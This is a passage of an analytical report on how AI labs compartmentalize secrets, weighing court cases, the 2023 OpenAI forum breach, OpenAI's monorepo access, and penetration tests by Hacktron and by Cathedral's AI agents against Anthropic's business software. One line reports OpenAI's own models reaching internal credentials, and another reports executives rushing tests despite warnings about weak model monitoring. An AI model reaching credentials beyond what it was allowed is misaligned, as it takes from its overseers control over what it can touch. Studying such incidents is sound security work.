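Court records include only the cases that companies detect and choose to pursue. In another dispute, OpenAI told a judge in October 2026 that a former employee had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts before returning to Apple, his previous employer (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files*, 2026). The files were about an unreleased device, not AI research. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the transfers through a forensic investigation that arose from Apple's trade-secret lawsuit against it.

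The employee allegedly sent some of the files on 2 June, his last day at OpenAI. Departing staff are an obvious group to check, but OpenAI says it discovered the transfers only because of a lawsuit. This admission reflects poorly on OpenAI's monitoring, which makes it more credible than a claim of strong security would be. Apple responded that it could not find any confidential OpenAI information. Both companies could be right if the files stayed in the employee's personal accounts. The court has made no findings.

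| Case | What the person took or allegedly took | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | More than 1,000 files | A later upload, then news of his start-up | 19 months from the first upload |
| Former OpenAI employee now at Apple | More than 100 files | An investigation prompted by a lawsuit | Up to about four months for the last known files |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Audio recordings | Staff found the recorder | About two days from its installation |

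In each of these cases, the person left evidence, such as a log entry or a physical device. None involves an engineer who remembered a method and used it in their next job. Compartments are best suited to preventing that kind of leak, which is also the least likely to produce a court record.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but an invented example shows how large the resulting distortion could be. Suppose that each year five employees across the industry take secrets as files and fifteen take them in their memories. If companies detect 60% of the first group and 2% of the second, they will find three file thefts a year but only one memory case about every three years. Someone reading the court records would conclude that file theft is ten times as common as taking secrets in memory, when it is only a third as common.

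Companies may also decide not to sue over a theft they have detected. Suing reveals to investors and rivals that the company lost something valuable, and it lets the defendant's lawyers request internal documents. A lab with weak compartments has more to fear from those requests than a lab with strong ones, so the cases that reach court may make the industry's controls look better than they are.

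The legal test adds to this bias. The owner of a secret has to show that its protections were reasonable, and prosecutors who want a conviction also have an interest in showing this. In its indictment, the Department of Justice opened its account of Google's security with the words "Google took reasonable measures", which repeat the language of the statute. A grand jury normally hears only the prosecution's side before it approves an indictment.

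A defendant accused of taking a secret has the opposite incentive, which is to show that thousands of colleagues could read it, that managers never reviewed the access list or that staff routinely copied the material into open folders. Trial testimony is therefore better evidence than the indictment, because a defence lawyer can ask a security manager exactly how many people were in the "subset of employees" and the manager has to answer under oath.

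## Break-ins and reports of wide internal access

Break-ins can test a lab's compartments in a way that policies, press statements and sworn testimony can't. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account can try to open files and find out what the lab actually lets that account open.

Outsiders can learn about compartments from a break-in, though, only if they know whose account the intruder used and which systems that account could and could not open. If the intruder did not enter a system, a barrier may have stopped them or they may not have tried. A lab also wants its losses to look small, while a security firm that has broken in wants them to look large.

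| Event | What outsiders reached | What stayed closed | Who says it stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | The systems that hold and build the models | Two anonymous people |
| Anthropic's publishing errors, March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 files and the source code of Claude Code | The models themselves | Anyone who looked at the files could check |
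| OpenAI's monorepo, July 2026 | The repository, through one employee's account | Unknown, because the testers stopped | The testers |
| Anthropic's business software, October 2026 | Salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages | Weights, source code and customers' conversations | Anthropic |

### The forum breach of 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. The New York Times revealed the theft in July 2024, in a story carried by The Star, citing two people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

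The barrier between the forum where staff discussed models and the systems where they built them therefore seems to have held. That barrier protects weights, but not a method that a researcher has explained in a forum post. The newspaper didn't report whether the stolen discussions were that specific, or how many employees could read the forum.

The two people may not have known first-hand which systems the hacker did not reach. OpenAI's executives told staff about the incident at an all-hands meeting in April 2023, so that part of their account may come from the executives. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, which could have checked the claim. The executives thought the hacker had acted alone, without links to any foreign state that they knew of, and they did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

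The company did not announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. By that standard, a company would not disclose the theft of a training method. The public learned of this breach 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people disclosed it, so there may well be other breaches that remain unreported.

Some employees worried that China could do the same thing. The Times pointed out that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to exclude people for their nationality, so it could not respond by refusing to hire Chinese researchers. Limiting what each employee can read avoids that problem, provided the limits depend on the employee's work rather than nationality. The Times also wrote in July 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were already "locking down their technical operations", which matches the date Maginative gives for the first changes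 that led to the tents.

### What five people told Reuters

On 3 November 2026, Reuters reported that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could also see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, according to five people familiar with the company's practices. The story, as carried by AsiaOne, says this was because OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo, and had in the past kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub.

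GitHub lets a company choose who can read each repository, but Plumb (2026) points out in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that these permissions don't separate directories inside a monorepo. GitHub can require a project's owners to approve changes to their part of the code, but anyone with access to the repository can still read it. A company that wants to hide a project from most of its engineers therefore has to put it in a separate repository.

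The monorepo's size and disorder may have deterred some would-be attackers until recently. Reuters' sources called it dense and complicated, and noted that AI agents can now sift through that much material. That protection had begun to weaken by 2025. That summer, French-Owen wrote on calv.info that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was "really good at working in a large codebase".

The five people said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar criticism under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

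Emails seen by New York Times reporters provide evidence of at least one such decision. In them, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the story as carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The emails were about monitoring models, and don't show that anyone proposed dividing up the monorepo and was refused.

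Labs may also have chosen wide access deliberately. According to EconoTimes, Reuters noted that the labs' comparatively open research practices help them recruit and encourage creative work. A lab that restricts internal access to its codebase loses some of those benefits, along with the ease of moving engineers between teams that French-Owen described.

Three of Reuters' sources also said that researchers' changes to internal tools for testing AI systems did not always go through regular security reviews, which could have left weaknesses, according to the summary of the report in Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly. These reviews could matter for compartmentalization because a testing tool with broad permissions may show its users material that they couldn't open directly.

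### Whether the monorepo contradicts the tents

OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate code repositories with strict access controls. It added that the monorepo does not contain all of its code, or critical details of its models such as the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

The five people's accounts seem to conflict with those of the sources who described the tents in 2025, perhaps partly because they describe different years. Some of the complaints go back to 2022, and Reuters reported that the research documents had been on Slack and GitHub in the past, whereas the tents apparently came into use around the summer of 2024.

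Differences in date can't fully explain why some reports describe restricted access at OpenAI and others describe wide access. French-Owen, who left OpenAI in mid-2025, described both a monorepo and Slack workspaces with various permissions. Outside testers reached the monorepo in July 2026. Unless OpenAI abandoned the tents soon after the press described them, the tents and the monorepo coexisted for about two years.

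The two accounts cover different kinds of work. The only closed project the Financial Times' sources described in any detail was o1, which depended on a new training method. French-Owen mostly wrote about product software, such as the code behind ChatGPT's conversations and the services that handle requests. An engineer could work on that code every day without needing to see o1's training recipe.

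Suppose a lab has 100 projects, with 90 in the monorepo and the ten most valuable in their own repositories. An engineer who works on two of the 90 can also read the other 88, which are unrelated to the job. That engineer would correctly tell a reporter that anyone with code access can see almost everything, while a researcher on one of the ten closed projects would correctly describe a strict system of clearances.

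OpenAI's reply is also consistent with a less tidy arrangement than this. OpenAI said that "much" of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories, so some of that work may not be. It also decides for itself which details of a model are critical. French-Owen came across "throwaway Jupyter notebooks from newly-minted PhDs" in the monorepo. Researchers use such notebooks to combine code, results and comments while they try things out, so at least some experimental work was there. He doesn't say what the notebooks were about, so they could have contained anything from a valuable method to a failed chart.

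The software that runs a finished model is another possible gap, because it has to match the model's design. Engineers who can read it may learn a good deal about that design even if the training code is stored elsewhere. OpenAI has not said publicly where it keeps this software.

Moving a project out of the monorepo later doesn't necessarily restrict access to it, either. The repository keeps old versions of its files, so the project's earlier code can remain readable there unless someone also removes the history.

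The accounts fit together best if OpenAI restricted a small number of projects and left most of the rest open to anyone with code access. If so, "information tenting" fairly describes how OpenAI treated o1 but is misleading when applied to the whole company. The accounts would contradict each other only if someone outside the o1 group had opened its training code in the monorepo while access was restricted, and Reuters reported nothing like that.

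The five people remain anonymous, and some of what they said may be out of date. But OpenAI responded by describing its separate repositories, and did not deny that employees have broad read access to its monorepo. If it had divided up the monorepo, it would have had good reason to say so.

### Hacktron and OpenAI's monorepo

In late July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, reached OpenAI's monorepo through an employee's account less than 72 hours after their first discovery. According to Plumb, they opened only one harmless pull request, a proposal to change the code. They did not read OpenAI's source code or test how much further they could go.

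The employee's account used for the pull request could almost certainly read the entire monorepo. Proposing a change to a private GitHub repository requires permission to read it, and that permission covers the whole repository. This supports what Reuters' five sources said about wide access, and it doesn't depend on their memories or motives. Hacktron had also published its findings weeks before Reuters ran its story.

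Hacktron's test provides no evidence about the separate repositories that OpenAI described in November. The researchers wrote that what they could "theoretically access was huge", and mentioned GitHub, Slack and emails because people can connect these services to OpenAI's products, but they didn't try to access them. Plumb does not report the employee's job, which matters because a research director's account might have opened several tents, while a web developer's might have opened nothing more sensitive than the monorepo.

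An employee who belongs to two closed projects may be careful never to mention one to members of the other. But if the employee connects the code, messages and email of both projects to one AI assistant, an intruder who takes over the assistant account can get all of that material, even if the lab's access lists are correct.

Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania who now advises companies, told Plumb that a monorepo concentrates risk but isn't dangerous in itself. He recommended giving coding agents their own narrow, short-lived permissions instead of letting them inherit an employee's. He also thought that code needing different levels of trust may not belong in the same monorepo. OpenAI says it uses separate repositories for much of its most sensitive work.

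OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its flaw about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report. But according to Business Standard, other independent testers told the New York Times that OpenAI initially disregarded them when they contacted it. They said they had found bugs in recent months that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, as well as flaws that would have let them see internal code and ChatGPT users' chat logs.

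The testers said that they could view the communications, but described access to the code as something the flaws would have made possible. As in 2023, staff messages were easier to reach than code. OpenAI's response is available mainly through a machine-written summary attached to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). According to the summary, the company claims to be committed to safety and to act promptly on reports. The quick repair after Hacktron's report is consistent with that claim, but one good response doesn't refute the testers who said OpenAI had brushed them off.

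OpenAI's own models also reached internal credentials in July 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

In October 2026, AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral, which four former staffers of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded a few months earlier, was testing Anthropic under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. The agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for tasks such as sales and administration, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

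Cathedral wrote in a draft report that the agents had reached employees' pay data, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they had never reached model weights, source code, customers' conversations or Claude's answers.

An Anthropic spokesperson said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break directly into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Headlines about the 12 hours left this out. If that is true, Anthropic's own systems did better than the headlines suggest. The claim comes from Anthropic, though, and a state-backed team could keep trying for much longer than a few days.

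Anthropic's list of what was not accessed does not include research methods. Weights and source code are files in known places, so a company can check its logs to see whether anyone opened them. Access to a method can be harder to check, because a method can also be a paragraph in a chat message or a one-line equation like those Amodei mentioned to Patel.

There is no evidence that it happened. The Slack messages "discussing advanced models" could have come from sales staff asking when a new Claude would be ready, which would fit Anthropic's statement that the affected systems belonged to sales, human resources and IT. If they came from researchers comparing training runs, the need-to-know rule that Amodei described had a serious gap. Publishing how many of the messages came from research channels would largely settle this without revealing their contents.

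The meeting transcripts pose a different problem because need-to-know depends heavily on people choosing whom to talk to, and until recently a conversation left no copy. Transcription software turns it into a searchable file, which may be stored with an outside supplier. Five researchers can follow the rule exactly, discussing a method only among themselves, and still leave a complete record of it in the lab's transcription system.

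Pay records and job offers could help a spy identify employees who know a lab's training methods, even though they don't contain those methods. Among a thousand technical employees, the few with extraordinary salaries are probably the ones whose knowledge the company most wants to keep.

The two companies disagree about how serious the access was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Both have a commercial interest in their version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies, so it benefits from publicity about getting into a well-known company's systems, and Anthropic needs customers to trust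 it with their data.

Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found significant problems. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems creates risks for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It closed the exposed paths and informed federal officials. According to 凤凰网, it also switched off the affected business software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. Anthropic has found no evidence that anyone other than Cathedral used the flaws, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). The company has not announced any change to which employees or outside applications can read Slack messages about its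 models.

### Anthropic's accidental publications

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed internal material twice in one week. In late March 2026, a misconfigured content management system, the software used to prepare its web pages, left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public. Five days later, a routine update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, included the program's full source code. Developers copied about 512,000 lines of it within hours, according to *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026).

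The exposed files included a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, the unreleased model that Fortune had reported on. Particle News' *anthropic confirms leaked claude mythos begins early trials* reports that Anthropic removed the files and blamed a content management error. The draft disclosed that the model existed and roughly what it could do. The same kinds of details were the first to leak about OpenAI's o1, and they are the hardest to keep secret as a launch approaches. Anthropic had finished training Mythos, and some people outside the company were already trying it.

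The leak therefore shows that information about a closed project leaves the research systems long before the public is supposed to see it, not that too many employees knew how Anthropic had trained the model. Someone has to write the announcement, someone else checks the legal wording, and the text goes into publishing software built to put things on the internet. None of these people needs the training recipe, but if a researcher had pasted a technical passage into the draft to help the writers, it would have been as exposed as the rest.

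The Claude Code leak involved more valuable technical material. The code covers how the assistant plans its work, remembers what it has done and uses other programs. Shazhaev argues that this layer does more than the underlying model to make an AI product commercially viable, and that labs should guard it with the same access controls as model weights. His article also promotes his own approach to building AI infrastructure, which gives him a reason to present the leak as a failure of the usual approach.

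The leaked code belongs to a product built around a model and does not explain how to train one, so by a strict definition it was not an algorithmic secret. Competitors can still learn a lot from it, and Anthropic can't take it back from the people who copied it. Futurism's *Agent Leak* reports that Anthropic blamed human error and said the leak involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. In that statement, Anthropic measured the damage by what happened to customers, as OpenAI did in its decision about the 2023 breach.

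Outsiders can't learn much from either mistake about who could read what inside Anthropic, since a small cleared team can also publish its files by accident. A rule requiring a second person to check each package before release, which Shazhaev recommends, would have been more relevant. Anthropic's two-party control may not have covered a web publishing tool or a coding assistant's release process.

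### OpenAI's security sprints

OpenAI has responded to the events of 2026 mainly by moving engineers to security work. Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, had taken over an effort to secure the company's internal systems. One of them said he had reassigned a quarter of the production engineers to it in August. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that 25% of its product engineers had taken part in its last "security sprint", according to EconoTimes. These are very probably the same engineers, in which case the company has confirmed the anonymous source's figure.

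The sprint focused on finding and fixing weaknesses, which makes it harder for outsiders to take over an employee's account but doesn't change what the employee can read. OpenAI has not said that it also moved projects out of the monorepo or reduced the number of people with access to it. The sprint may even have widened access temporarily, because a quarter of the product engineers spent weeks working in the company's systems, and people who repair a system usually need access to it.

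OpenAI also said that researchers from Cathedral would join its next sprint and work with its teams and models. It announced this a week after the start-up disclosed that it had entered Anthropic's systems, while Anthropic was accusing Cathedral of breaking the rules. OpenAI may have been impressed by the result, or pleased to be seen hiring people who embarrassed a competitor. It also plans to more than quadruple its rewards for reports of critical flaws, but it has not published the new amounts or a starting date.

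Larger rewards will attract more testers to the perimeter, but are less likely to produce evidence about compartments, because responsible testers stop once they have proved that they can get in. Hacktron stopped after one pull request, and Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible. Both were right to hold back, but this meant they did little or no testing of compartments.

Testers invited to work inside OpenAI can go further if the company lets them try to open its closed projects and publishes the result. As of 3 November 2026, OpenAI had not announced a start date for the sprint.
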